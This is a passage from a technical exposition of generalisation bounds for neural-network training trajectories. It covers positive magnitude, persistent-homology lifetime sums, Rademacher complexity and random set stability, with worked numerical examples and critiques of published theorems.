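$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal{W}}e^{-s\,\mathrm{dist}(w,v)}\,b_v=1\quad\text{for every }w\in\mathcal{W}.$$

For two points at distance $r$, symmetry makes the weights equal, so $b(1+e^{-sr})=1$ and

$$\mathrm{Mag}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-sr}}.$$

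This is 1.05 for $sr=0.1$, 1.46 for $sr=1$ and 1.99 for $sr=5$. The two points count as roughly one when they are close compared with $1/s$, and as roughly two when far apart. Tom Leinster's *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) traces the definition to work on biodiversity by Solow and Polasky, where the points are species and the distances are, for example, genetic differences. They called the result the "effective number of species".

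*The geometry of magnitude for finite metric spaces* (Devriendt, 2025) gives an example with three points. Two are 2 apart and the third is 100 from both. The magnitude is about 1.005 at scale $s=0.0001$, 2.10 at $s=0.1$ and 3.00 at $s=5$, so the set looks like one point, then two, then three as $s$ increases.

Some sets of five or more points have no magnitude, because the equations for the weights have no solution. With Euclidean distances or average differences in loss, the equations always have a solution, which is unique once iterates at distance zero are merged into one point.

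### Positive magnitude

Weights can be negative. Suppose one network makes no training errors and ten others each make a single error, on ten different examples. Take the fraction of examples on which two networks' errors differ as the distance. Each of the ten is then $1/n$ from the first network and $2/n$ from the others. With $a=e^{-s/n}$, the equations give

$$b_{\text{other}}=\frac{1}{1+a},\qquad b_{\text{first}}=\frac{1-9a}{1+a}.$$

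When $s$ is small compared with $n$, the first network has a weight of about −4 and the other ten have weights of about 1/2 each. The magnitude, which is the sum of these weights, is therefore close to 1, as expected for such similar networks.

Andreeva and colleagues could not derive a useful generalisation bound from magnitude itself. They found the known lower bounds on magnitude in terms of covering numbers impractical for their purpose. They therefore define the positive magnitude, $\mathrm{PMag}(s\mathcal{W})$, as the sum of the positive weights only, which is about 5 in this example. At a large enough scale, all weights are positive and positive magnitude equals magnitude.

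### Massart's lemma with an effective count

Theorem 3.5 follows from Massart's lemma with the number of vectors replaced by the positive magnitude. For fixed random signs $\epsilon_i$, the score of $w$ is $f(w)=\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\ell(w,z_i)$. The Rademacher complexity is the largest score over $\mathcal{W}$, averaged over the signs. The link between distance and loss implies $f(w)-f(v)\le L\,\mathrm{dist}(w,v)$ for any two vectors $w$ and $v$.

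Let $\hat w$ be the vector with the highest score, and use the weights at scale $Ls$. Dropping the negative weights from the equation for $\hat w$ can only increase its left-hand side, so

$$1\le\sum_v e^{-Ls\,\mathrm{dist}(\hat w,v)}\,b_v^+\le\sum_v e^{-s(f(\hat w)-f(v))}\,b_v^+,$$

where $b_v^+$ is $b_v$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying both sides by $e^{sf(\hat w)}$ gives

$$e^{s\max_wf(w)}\le\sum_v b_v^+\,e^{sf(v)}.$$

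The proof of Massart's lemma uses the same inequality with every weight equal to 1. The weighted version lets near-duplicates share a weight, because their scores cannot differ by much.

The rest of the proof is unchanged. The weights do not depend on the signs, and the average of $e^{sf(v)}$ over the signs is at most $e^{s^2B^2/(2n)}$ for each $v$. Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality,

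$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le\frac1s\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal{W})+\frac{sB^2}{2n}.$$

Combining this with the Rademacher bound for random sets gives Theorem 3.5:

$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\le\frac2s\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal{W}_S)+\frac{sB^2}{n}+\mathrm{Dep}.$$

Subtracting $B/2$ from all the losses would replace $sB^2/n$ with $sB^2/(4n)$ without changing the differences between scores. Andreeva and colleagues also extend the argument to infinite compact sets, using a signed measure instead of the list of weights. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* adapts the lifetime sum and the positive magnitude to models that generate images by gradually removing noise.

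### The choice of scale

The inequality for the Rademacher complexity holds for all $s$ at once, so choosing $s$ after seeing the trajectory requires no union bound. The same is true of $\alpha$ in the lifetime-sum bound.

As $s$ grows, every weight tends to 1 and the positive magnitude tends to the number of distinct iterates. If it has reached 5,000, the best scale is

$$s=\frac{\sqrt{2n\log5{,}000}}{B}\approx923,$$

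and the two complexity terms add up to 3.7 points, exactly the result of counting. To do better, positive magnitude has to find many near-duplicates at a scale fine enough to keep $\frac2s$ small.

Andreeva and colleagues mostly set the scale to $s=\sqrt n\approx224$, which gives the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$. With $L=B=1$, the complexity terms are then $(2\log\mathrm{PMag}+1)/\sqrt n$. They equal 8.1 points if all 5,000 iterates count separately, and are smaller than the term based on counting iterates only if the positive magnitude is below 38.

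They also try $s=0.01$, where the first term is $200\log\mathrm{PMag}$ and exceeds 100 points whenever positive magnitude is above 1.005. They suggest that the bound may stay finite as $s\to0$, because positive magnitude then tends to 1. The eleven networks above are a counterexample, because their positive magnitude tends to 5. Their first term is therefore about 32,000 points at $s=0.01$ and grows without limit as $s$ shrinks.

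With the distances used here, ordinary magnitude does tend to 1 as the scale tends to 0. *The small-scale limit of magnitude and the one-point property* (2023) recalls a theorem of Leinster and Meckes that covers these cases, and shows that for other finite metric spaces the limit can be any number from 1 upwards. But the proof of Theorem 3.5 needs the sum of the positive weights alone, which can stay well above 1 even when the sum of all the weights tends to 1. The quantity computed at a small scale may still vary with the generalisation gap, but the theorem does not explain why it would.

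### Three distances

The experiments measure distance in three ways. The first is the Euclidean distance between weight vectors, for which the bound requires a Lipschitz loss. The 0–1 loss is not Lipschitz because it jumps when a small change in the weights flips a prediction. For a smoother loss, evaluating the bound requires the Lipschitz constant $L$, which is hard to determine for a deep network.

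The second is the data-dependent pseudometric, computed from the loss that the optimiser minimises, usually the cross-entropy. It satisfies the condition with $L=1$ by definition. However, the theorems assume losses between 0 and $B$, and the cross-entropy has no upper bound. Andreeva and colleagues also measure the generalisation gap in accuracy rather than in the loss used to compute the distance.

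The third distance uses the same formula with the 0–1 loss, as in the example of the eleven networks. Here $L=B=1$, and the distance and the gap are defined with the same loss. Only this distance fully satisfies the assumptions of the theorems.

For a given loss, the average difference in loss never gives a worse lifetime-sum bound than any other permitted distance. If we measure the edges of the other distance's minimum spanning tree by the difference in loss, each edge becomes at most $L$ times as long, so $E_\alpha$ for the loss distance is at most $L^\alpha$ times the other lifetime sum. The constant $K_{n,\alpha}$ contains the same factor $L^\alpha$. Euclidean distance therefore cannot tighten Theorem 3.4, though it can be useful for comparing training runs.

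### Computing the complexity terms

Both complexity terms can be computed from just the matrix of distances between iterates. For 5,000 iterates, there are about 12.5 million pairs. Obtaining the distances takes the most computation, and the amount depends on the kind of distance used.

Computing Euclidean distances between iterates requires storing the weights of every iterate. For the smallest vision transformer in the experiments, which has 2.7 million parameters, 5,000 iterates at 32 bits per weight take up 54 gigabytes. Andreeva and colleagues compress the weight vectors with a sparse random projection, except for the graph networks, which were small enough not to need it. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a number of dimensions proportional to $\log5{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to preserve all squared distances to within a fraction $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ this ratio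 is about 3,400, regardless of the size of the network. An error of 5% in the lifetime sum changes the logarithm in the bound by only about 0.05.

Computing distances based on losses requires running every iterate on every training example, or 250 million evaluations for 5,000 iterates and 50,000 images. Andreeva and colleagues instead use a random 10% of the training data, or 9% for two of the transformers on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, they found that the lifetime sum and magnitude changed little under this subsampling. Individual short distances are less reliable. Two networks whose errors differ on 50 of 50,000 examples would differ on about 5 in a subset of 5,000, give or take 2.

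The persistent homology library giotto-ph then computes the lifetime sum, always with $\alpha=1$. Computing magnitude requires solving a system of 5,000 linear equations for the weights. Andreeva and colleagues use preconditioned conjugate gradients, an iterative method that improves an approximate solution by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. The system is harder to solve at small scales, because all entries of the matrix are then close to 1 and the equations are nearly identical. For two points, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is about $2/(sr)$, which is 20,000 when $sr=0.0001$.

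Tuci and colleagues use the same software and method in their 2025 experiments, but sample 1,500 of the 5,000 iterates to reduce computation. They use these topological quantities to study how the trajectory's shape relates to the generalisation gap. However, they estimate the size of their own bound from the number of iterates, using Massart's lemma, which avoids computing Lipschitz constants.

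## Topological terms and the Rademacher complexity of the same trajectory

Massart's lemma, covering numbers, lifetime sums and positive magnitude all bound the same quantity from above, the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory. Andreeva and colleagues start both of their proofs from the bound for random sets,

$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W}_S)+\mathrm{Dep},$$

and then replace the Rademacher complexity with an upper limit based on the lifetime sum or the positive magnitude. The dependence term stays the same throughout, so a topological bound can never be tighter than the Rademacher bound for the same trajectory. If the topological terms have an advantage, it must be that they describe the trajectory's geometry, are easier to interpret or predict the gap better.

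Leroux and colleagues call covering numbers "largely geometry-blind" and present the two topological terms as refinements. The lifetime sum cannot improve on the covering bound at its best radius, because the proof uses the sum only to bound the covering number, though the sum may describe the trajectory in more detail. The positive magnitude bound does not rely on covering numbers and can be smaller than the covering bound.

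### Three iterates and four training points

Suppose a run on four training points visits three networks. The first network makes no errors, the second errs on the first point, and the third errs on the first two. Their loss vectors under the 0–1 loss are $(0,0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$.

Only the first two random signs matter. The best score, before dividing by 4, is the largest of $0$, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$. It equals 2 for the signs $(+,+)$, 1 for $(+,-)$, and 0 for the other two sign pairs. The average is $3/4$, so the Rademacher complexity is $3/16\approx0.19$.

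Massart's lemma, in the form that uses only the number of vectors and the range of the loss, gives a bound of $\sqrt{2\log3/4}\approx0.74$. This bound is uninformative, because the Rademacher complexity of losses between 0 and 1 never exceeds $1/2$. Centring the loss vectors at $(\frac12,\frac12,0,0)$ makes the largest distance from the centre $r=\sqrt{1/2}$ and lowers the bound to 0.26.

For positive magnitude, the distances between neighbouring networks are $1/4$, and the distance between the first and the last is $1/2$. With $a=e^{-s/4}$, the weights are $\frac{1}{1+a}$ for the two outer networks and $\frac{1-a}{1+a}$ for the middle one. All of them are positive, and their sum is $1+2\tanh(s/8)$. With $L=B=1$ and $n=4$, the limit $\frac1s\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal{W})+\frac{sB^2}{2n}$ on the Rademacher complexity becomes

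$$\frac1s\log\big(1+2\tanh(s/8)\big)+\frac s8,$$

which is about $0.25+3s/32$ for small $s$. It falls to 0.25 as the scale goes to zero.

The minimum spanning tree has two edges of length $1/4$, so $E_1=1/2$. Theorem 3.4 corresponds to the radius $\delta=B/(2L\sqrt n)=1/4$ in the covering inequality, which then gives an upper bound of $1+2\cdot\frac12/\frac14=5$ balls, although a single ball around the middle network covers all three networks. The theorem's complexity terms bound the Rademacher complexity by 1.40.

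A more direct argument makes better use of the tree. Pick any iterate as the root and subtract its losses from all the others, which does not change the Rademacher complexity. The score of an iterate is now the sum of the score changes along the path from the root, so it is at most the sum of the positive changes over all edges. Each change is symmetric around zero and, with the loss-based distance, no larger than the edge length $|e|$. Its positive part therefore averages at most $|e|/2$, and

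$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le\tfrac12E_1(\mathcal{W}).$$

This also gives 0.25 here. The bound grows in proportion to the tree's length rather than the logarithm of that length, so it is useful only for a trajectory whose losses barely change.

The table also covers the case where the same three networks make zero, one and two errors on 50,000 training points. All values are in percentage points.

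| Limit on the Rademacher complexity | 4 points | 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 18.75 | 0.0015 |
| Half the lifetime sum | 25.0 | 0.0020 |
| Positive magnitude, $s\to0$ | 25.0 | 0.0020 |
| Massart's lemma, best centre | 26.2 | 0.0021 |
| Positive magnitude, $s=\sqrt n$ | 44.9 | 0.23 |
| Massart's lemma, from the number of iterates | 74.1 | 0.66 |
| Lifetime sum, Theorem 3.4 with $\alpha=1$ | 139.7 | 0.57 |

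With 50,000 points, the lifetime sum gives a tighter bound than counting iterates but is still almost 400 times the exact value. Positive magnitude can also be exact. For the first two networks alone, its limit as $s\to0$ equals their Rademacher complexity, which is half the distance between them, or $1/8$ with four training points. The covering bound is at least $1/4$ for the same pair.

### Why distances between losses overstate the complexity

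The proofs for positive magnitude and the lifetime sum assume that the scores of two networks can differ by as much as the distance between them. That happens only if the random signs all favour the same network. If the networks' errors differ on $k$ training examples, the distance is $k/n$, but the difference in score is typically about $\sqrt{k}/n$. For $k=500$ and $n=50{,}000$, the distance is 1 percentage point and the typical difference in score is about 0.045 percentage points.

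Massart's lemma avoids this loss when $r$ is the actual length of the longest loss vector. Under the 0–1 loss, $r^2$ is the largest number of training errors that any iterate makes. If $e$ is the corresponding error rate and the run has $T$ iterates, then

$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le2\sqrt{\frac{2e\log T}{n}}.$$

Suppose each of 5,000 iterates misclassifies its own random 250 of the 50,000 training examples. Theorem 3.4 with $\alpha=1$ then gives complexity terms of 5.0 percentage points, counting iterates gives 3.7, and positive magnitude gives about 2.0 at its best scale. The formula above gives 0.26, and twice the exact Rademacher complexity is about 0.23.

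Under the 0–1 loss, the Rademacher complexity of a trajectory is zero if every iterate classifies every training example correctly, however far the weights move. Andreeva and colleagues start recording from networks with 100% training accuracy, so the complexity of their trajectories comes entirely from the training errors of later iterates.

### Estimating the complexity directly

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes a computationally demanding Monte Carlo simulation for estimating the Rademacher complexity of a class of models. The simulation searches for the best model again for each draw of the signs. This search is trivial for a recorded trajectory, because the trajectory contains only a few thousand models and their losses are already known.

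The first step is to compute and store the loss of every iterate on every training example. With 5,000 iterates and 50,000 examples, the table has 250 million entries, which take up about 31 megabytes for the 0–1 loss at one bit each. The next step is to draw 50,000 random signs, one per example, compute each iterate's score, and record the largest. Repeating this step with fresh signs and averaging the maxima gives an estimate of the Rademacher complexity.

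Each draw takes 250 million additions, so 100 draws take 25 billion. A full matrix of loss-based distances requires the same network evaluations plus 625 billion comparisons, one for each of 12.5 million pairs of iterates on each of 50,000 examples. Using 10% of the examples, as Andreeva and colleagues do, still leaves about 62 billion comparisons.

A hundred draws are enough for most purposes. Flipping one sign in one draw changes the average of the maxima by at most $2B/(100n)$, so by McDiarmid's inequality the estimate is too low by more than 0.11 points with probability at most 5%. Subtracting one iterate's losses from every iterate's losses usually reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

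One can also subsample the training data, but this makes the estimate larger. The score on the full sample is the average of the scores on random subsets of a given size, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. The complexity on a random 10% of the examples is therefore, on average, at least as large as the complexity on all of them, and typically about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as large.

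There seems to be no published direct estimate of the Rademacher complexity of a training trajectory. Andreeva and colleagues compare their topological measures with fractal dimensions and the variance of the gradients, but not with the Rademacher complexity that their theorems bound. Tuci and colleagues bound it using Massart's lemma. A direct estimate would be a natural baseline, since it would show whether the topological measures predict the generalisation gap better than the quantity they approximate.

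### A lower bound

A small upper bound on the Rademacher complexity guarantees a small gap if the dependence term is small too. Dupuis and colleagues ask what a large complexity implies, and prove a lower bound on the largest absolute difference between the two risks,

$$G_S^{\mathrm{abs}}(\mathcal{W})=\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\big|\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)\big|.$$

For a set fixed in advance, a ghost-sample argument in the reverse direction shows that the average of $G_S^{\mathrm{abs}}(\mathcal{W})$ is at least half the average Rademacher complexity minus $B/(2\sqrt n)$. The subtracted term comes from removing the population risk from the sum with random signs. Theorem 15 extends this to random sets in the same way as the upper bound. With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over $S$ and $\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S$,

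$$G_S^{\mathrm{abs}}(\mathcal{W})\ge\frac12\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})-\frac{B}{2\sqrt n}-\frac1\lambda\left(\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})+\log\frac1\zeta\right)-\frac{CB^2\lambda}{n}.$$

The published formula omits the logarithm of the density ratio, but the general theorem it follows from includes that term. Dupuis and colleagues leave the constant $C$ unspecified, but McDiarmid's inequality gives $C=9/32$, because replacing one training point changes the absolute gap by at most $B/n$ and half the Rademacher complexity by at most $B/(2n)$.

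With this constant and the best $\lambda$, the lower bound is positive only if

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})>\frac{B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

No realistic run meets this condition. By Massart's lemma, the Rademacher complexity of $T$ iterates is at most $B\sqrt{\log T/(2n)}$. Even if the log density ratio is zero, $T$ would have to exceed $10^{18}$ at $\zeta=0.05$ for the condition to hold.

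The theorem is informative for very rich sets. If a random set contains classifiers for every labelling of 50,000 training inputs, its complexity is $1/2$. The lower bound is then about 24 points when the log density ratio is zero, and it stays positive until that ratio reaches about 2,700 nats. But a large absolute gap doesn't necessarily mean poor generalisation, since it can also come from a classifier whose training error is far above its population risk. All the large differences in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example arise this way.

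### Algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity

A generalisation bound based on the Rademacher complexity of a trajectory needs a separate dependence term because swapping training points with ghost points changes the trajectory. *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2023) avoids that term by using a larger set that the swaps don't change.

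Take two independent samples $S_+$ and $S_-$ of $n$ points each. For any string of signs $\sigma$, the mixed sample $S_\sigma$ takes its $i$-th point from $S_+$ if $\sigma_i=+1$ and from $S_-$ if $\sigma_i=-1$. Let $A(S)$ be the parameter vector that the algorithm returns on $S$. The set

$$\widehat{\mathcal{W}}=\{A(S_\sigma):\sigma\in\{-1,+1\}^n\}$$

contains the outputs on all $2^n$ mixed samples. The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is $\mathrm{Rad}_{S_+}(\widehat{\mathcal{W}})$, and the main result is

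$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[G_S(A(S))\big]\le2\,\mathbb{E}_{S_+,S_-}\big[\mathrm{Rad}_{S_+}(\widehat{\mathcal{W}})\big].$$

The proof follows the one for fixed sets. Swapping a point of $S_+$ with its partner in $S_-$ changes which mixed sample produces which output, but the set of outputs stays the same. The result assumes a deterministic algorithm, so it applies to SGD if the initial weights and the batch order are fixed. Sachs and colleagues bound the gap of a single output, but the same proof covers the worst-case gap over a trajectory if $\widehat{\mathcal{W}}$ contains every iterate from every mixed sample.

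Unlike mutual information, this complexity is never infinite. It also distinguishes the two learners that the ordinary Rademacher complexity could not. It is zero for the learner that always returns the same vector. For the learner that memorises random labels, it averages $1/4$, like the modified complexity of Foster and colleagues, so the bound again equals the true gap.

The version that holds with high probability is weaker. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the gap is at most

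$$4\,\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{S_+,S_-}\mathrm{Rad}_{S_+}(\widehat{\mathcal{W}})+B\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\zeta)}{n}},$$

where the essential supremum is the largest value over all pairs of samples, ignoring cases of probability zero. Rare samples can therefore determine the bound, as they can with total mutual information. For the memorising learner, the worst case is a sample in which the default answer is always wrong, and the first term alone is then 200 points.

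Computing the complexity from its definition would require $2^n$ training runs and a second sample. With $n = 50{,}000$ examples, $2^n$ has more than 15,000 digits, so Tuci and colleagues dismiss the approach as impractical. In practice, one has to prove a bound on the complexity, as Sachs and colleagues do for several special cases.

One case is SGD on a strongly convex, smooth loss, which neural networks do not have. Each step then multiplies the distance between any two weight vectors by at most $\gamma<1$. Two runs that use the same examples in their last $m$ steps end within $\gamma^mR$ of each other, where $R$ is the diameter of the parameter space, so about $2^m$ balls of that radius cover all the outputs, however many weights the model has. For $n=50{,}000$, $B=L=R=1$ and $\zeta=0.05$, the resulting bound is 18 points at $\gamma=0.9$ and 53 points at $\gamma=0.99$.

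Sachs and colleagues also state a bound in terms of a fractal dimension for finite sets. Let $\nabla$ be the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour, $\Delta$ the diameter of the set, and $N$ the fewest subsets of diameter at most $\nabla$, each with at least two points, that cover it. The finite Minkowski dimension is $\log N/\log(\Delta/\nabla)$. The three iterates above have $\nabla=1/4$, $\Delta=1/2$ and $N=2$, so their dimension is 1, although their box-counting dimension is zero. But the bound multiplies the dimension by $\log(\Delta/\nabla)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves

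$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le L\nabla+B\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}.$$

This is a covering bound at one particular radius, and for the three iterates it gives 0.67.

### What each approach requires

The table compares the main approaches. In their standard high-probability forms, all of them assume a bounded loss. The bounds of Tuci and colleagues hold only on average over training sets and the algorithm's randomness.

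| Approach | Further assumptions | Treatment of data dependence | What one can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rademacher bound for a fixed set | The set does not depend on the sample | None needed | The complexity in principle, but the search is hard for networks |
| Rademacher bound for random sets (Dupuis and colleagues) | The density ratio exists | Log density ratio or KL divergence | The complexity of one run; the KL divergence can be bounded for Langevin dynamics |
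| Fractal dimensions | Usually a Lipschitz loss, and a limit of small radii or many examples | A constant $M$, mutual information or log density ratio | A fitted slope, although a finite run has dimension zero |
| Lifetime sum and positive magnitude (Andreeva and colleagues) | The density ratio exists, and distances limit differences in loss | Total mutual information | Both complexity terms, if $L$ is known |
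| Algorithm-dependent complexity (Sachs and colleagues) | The data and random bits determine the output | A larger set, with outputs from all mixed samples | Mathematical upper bounds in special cases |
| Random set stability (Tuci and colleagues) | Replacing training points changes the available losses only slightly | A stability parameter | The complexity of one run, and an optimistic estimate of stability from retraining |

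## Algorithmic stability in place of mutual information

Algorithmic stability measures how much the losses change when one training example is replaced, so it can be small even when mutual information is useless. For example, the average of $n$ numbers changes little when one of them changes, yet its mutual information with the sample is infinite. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff gave the standard definition for single outputs in 2002, and later papers extended it to whole trajectories.

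### Stability of a single output

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use a version for randomised algorithms. An algorithm that returns $w_{S,U}$ is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every data point $z$ and any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

$$\mathbb{E}_U\big[\ell(w_{S,U},z)-\ell(w_{S',U},z)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Both runs use the same randomness $U$, for example the same batch order.

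The average generalisation gap is then at most $\varepsilon$. To see this, let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z_i$ replaced by a fresh point $z_i'$. The population risk of $w_S$ is its average loss at $z_i'$. Exchanging the names of $z_i$ and $z_i'$ turns this into the average loss of $w_{S^{(i)}}$ at $z_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G_S(w_S)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w_{S^{(i)}},z_i)-\ell(w_S,z_i)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

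For the learner that returns the average of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, with squared loss, $\varepsilon$ is at most $2/n$. With 1,000 numbers, this limit is 0.002, while the true gap is 0.00017. For the learner that memorises its training set, $\varepsilon$ is 1, because removing an example can change the loss on that example from 0 to 1.

Hardt and colleagues bound $\varepsilon$ for SGD by running it on two neighbouring training sets with the same batch order. Suppose the loss is convex, smooth and $L$-Lipschitz, and each step uses one example. If both runs draw the same example, a small enough gradient step cannot increase the distance between their weights. If they draw the example that differs, which has probability $1/n$, a step of size $\eta$ adds at most $2\eta L$. After $T$ steps the average distance is at most $2L\eta T/n$, and

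$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2\eta T}{n}.$$

With 50,000 examples, 5,000 steps of size 0.01 and $L=1$, this is 0.2 percentage points.

### Stability of a set

Foster and colleagues extended the definition to data-dependent sets. The sets $\mathcal{W}_S$ are $\beta$-stable if, for any two samples that differ in one point, every vector in one set has a partner in the other whose loss is within $\beta$ on every possible data point. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the inverse temperature of Langevin dynamics.) For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

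$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}^\diamond+(1+2\beta n)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

$\mathrm{Rad}^\diamond$ is the average of a modified Rademacher complexity that mixes two samples. The factor $1+2\beta n$ comes from McDiarmid's inequality, because replacing one training point changes the worst-case gap by at most $1/n+2\beta$. For 50,000 examples and $\zeta=0.05$, the last term is 1.6 points at $\beta=1/n$ and 55 points at $\beta=0.001$.

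A fixed set has $\beta=0$, so the bound reduces to the usual Rademacher bound. When the algorithm outputs a single vector, one can replace $2\,\mathrm{Rad}^\diamond$ by $\beta$, which gives a stability bound. In general, one can replace it by $\beta$ plus the average spread of the losses within a set, so the complexity term is unnecessary if all the vectors in the set have similar losses.

Computing the modified complexity exactly takes $2^n$ training runs for each pair of samples. Sampling random sign strings would give an estimate with one training run per string, but this still requires a second sample of $n$ points, which could be used to measure the generalisation gap directly.

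### Random set stability

In *Mutual Information Free Topological Generalization Bounds via Stability*, Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025) adapt the definition so that the ordinary Rademacher complexity of one trajectory is enough. They released the paper in July 2025 and revised it in January 2026 under the title *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*.

Random set stability compares two training runs that share a random seed, the second with $J$ of the examples replaced. A network is chosen from the first trajectory, and the choice may depend on the first training set. It could be the network with the largest generalisation gap, for instance. The second trajectory must then contain a network whose loss at any given data point differs from that of the chosen network by at most $\beta J$, on average over seeds. The two networks may come from different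 iterations.

Formally, a data-dependent selection is a rule $\omega$ that picks a vector $\omega(\mathcal{W}_{S,U},S)$ from the set. The algorithm is random-set-stable with parameter $\beta$ if for every such rule there is a map $\omega'$, with $\omega'(\mathcal{W},w)\in\mathcal{W}$, such that for all $J$, all $z$ and all $S$ and $S'$ that differ in $J$ points,

$$\mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big|\ell(w,z)-\ell(\omega'(\mathcal{W}_{S',U},w),z)\big|\Big]\le\beta J,\qquad w=\omega(\mathcal{W}_{S,U},S).$$

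Unlike that of Foster and colleagues, this definition averages over the algorithm's randomness, so a few random seeds with no good match have little effect.

### The central lemma

Let $J$ divide $n$, and let $\tilde S_J$ be a sample of $J$ fresh points, independent of $S$ and $U$. The central lemma of Tuci and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_S(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]\le2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Rad}_{\tilde S_J}(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]+2J\beta.$$

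Swapping training points with ghost points fails for trajectories, and the proof repairs this step. It divides the training set $S$ into blocks of $J$ points and draws two more samples, $S'$ and $S''$. Let $w^*$ be the vector in $\mathcal{W}_{S,U}$ with the largest gap. On average, this gap equals the loss of $w^*$ on $S''$ minus its loss on $S$, and one can compute this difference block by block.

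For each block, the proof replaces the block's points with the corresponding points of $S'$ and retrains with the same randomness. By stability, the new trajectory contains a partner of $w^*$. Using the partner instead of $w^*$ changes the loss on $S''$ and the loss on $S$ by at most $J\beta$ each, which gives the term $2J\beta$. The partner still depends on the original block, so the proof takes the supremum over the whole new trajectory.

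That trajectory has never seen the original block. Exchanging the names of the original and replacement points turns it back into $\mathcal{W}_{S,U}$ without changing any expectation, because all the points are independent draws from $\mu$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_S(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]\le2J\beta+\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}_{S,U}}\frac1J\sum_{i=1}^J\big(\ell(w,z_i'')-\ell(w,z_i')\big)\right].$$

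The trajectory is now independent of every data point in the sum, so the ghost-sample argument applies and gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity on $J$ fresh points.

### Choosing the block size

The lemma covers both older theories as special cases, up to constants. When the algorithm has a single output and $J=1$, the Rademacher complexity is zero and the bound is $2\beta$, twice the classical stability bound. When the set is fixed, $\beta=0$, and taking $J=n$ gives the classical Rademacher bound on the average worst-case gap.

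With $J=1$, twice the Rademacher complexity of a trajectory is the largest loss minus the smallest among its iterates at a single point. The average worst-case gap is therefore at most $2\beta$ plus the average of this difference at a new example. Under the 0–1 loss, that average is the share of new examples that some iterates classify correctly and others misclassify.

Larger blocks lower the complexity but raise the cost of stability. With Massart's lemma and centred loss vectors, the bound for $T$ iterates is

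$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{J}}+2J\beta.$$

The best block size is $J=\frac12(B^2\log T/\beta^2)^{1/3}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_S(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]\le3\,(B^2\beta\log T)^{1/3}.$$

If $\beta$ is of order $1/n$, the bound shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$.

For $\beta=1/n$, 50,000 examples, 5,000 iterates and $B=1$, the best block size $J$ is about 1,400 examples, and the bound is 17 percentage points. Tuci and colleagues do not centre the loss vectors, which raises the bound to 26 percentage points. Their appendix also gives a formula for the best $J$ with $\log T$ in the denominator instead of the numerator, which would raise the bound further, to 38 percentage points.

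The bound is below 100 points only if $\beta\log T<1/27$. For 5,000 iterates, $\beta$ must be below 0.0043, however many training examples there are.

### Fractal and topological versions

The remaining theorems insert known limits on the Rademacher complexity and set $J=\beta^{-2/3}$. For the lifetime sum and $0<\alpha\le1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_S(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]\le\beta^{1/3}\Big(2+2B+2B\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\log(1+K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha(\mathcal{W}_{S,U}))}\Big).$$

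For positive magnitude at any fixed scale $s>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G_S(\mathcal{W}_{S,U})\big]\le\frac2s\,\mathbb{E}\log\mathrm{PMag}(Ls\,\mathcal{W}_{S,U})+sB^2\beta^{2/3}+2\beta^{1/3}.$$

The natural scale is now about $\beta^{-1/3}$, or 37 for $\beta=1/50{,}000$, whereas the bound with mutual information uses $\sqrt n\approx224$. The constant $L$ only has to limit how fast the loss varies between members of the trajectory, but it must do so for every possible data point.

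These bounds multiply the complexity by $\beta^{1/3}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the trajectory's shape more weight. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\beta=1/n$, the factor is six times as large. For 5,000 iterates with $\alpha=1$, $L=B=1$ and an average tree edge of 0.1, the lifetime-sum bound is 39 points. The version with mutual information gives 5.5 points plus the dependence term, so it is the larger of the two once $I_\infty$ exceeds about 1,200 nats. A bound based on the number of iterates, with the same block size and the same uncentred form of Massart's lemma, gives 28 points, so here too the lifetime sum does not improve on the count.

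The fractal version uses the box-counting dimension $D$ of the trajectory. For all sufficiently small $\delta$,

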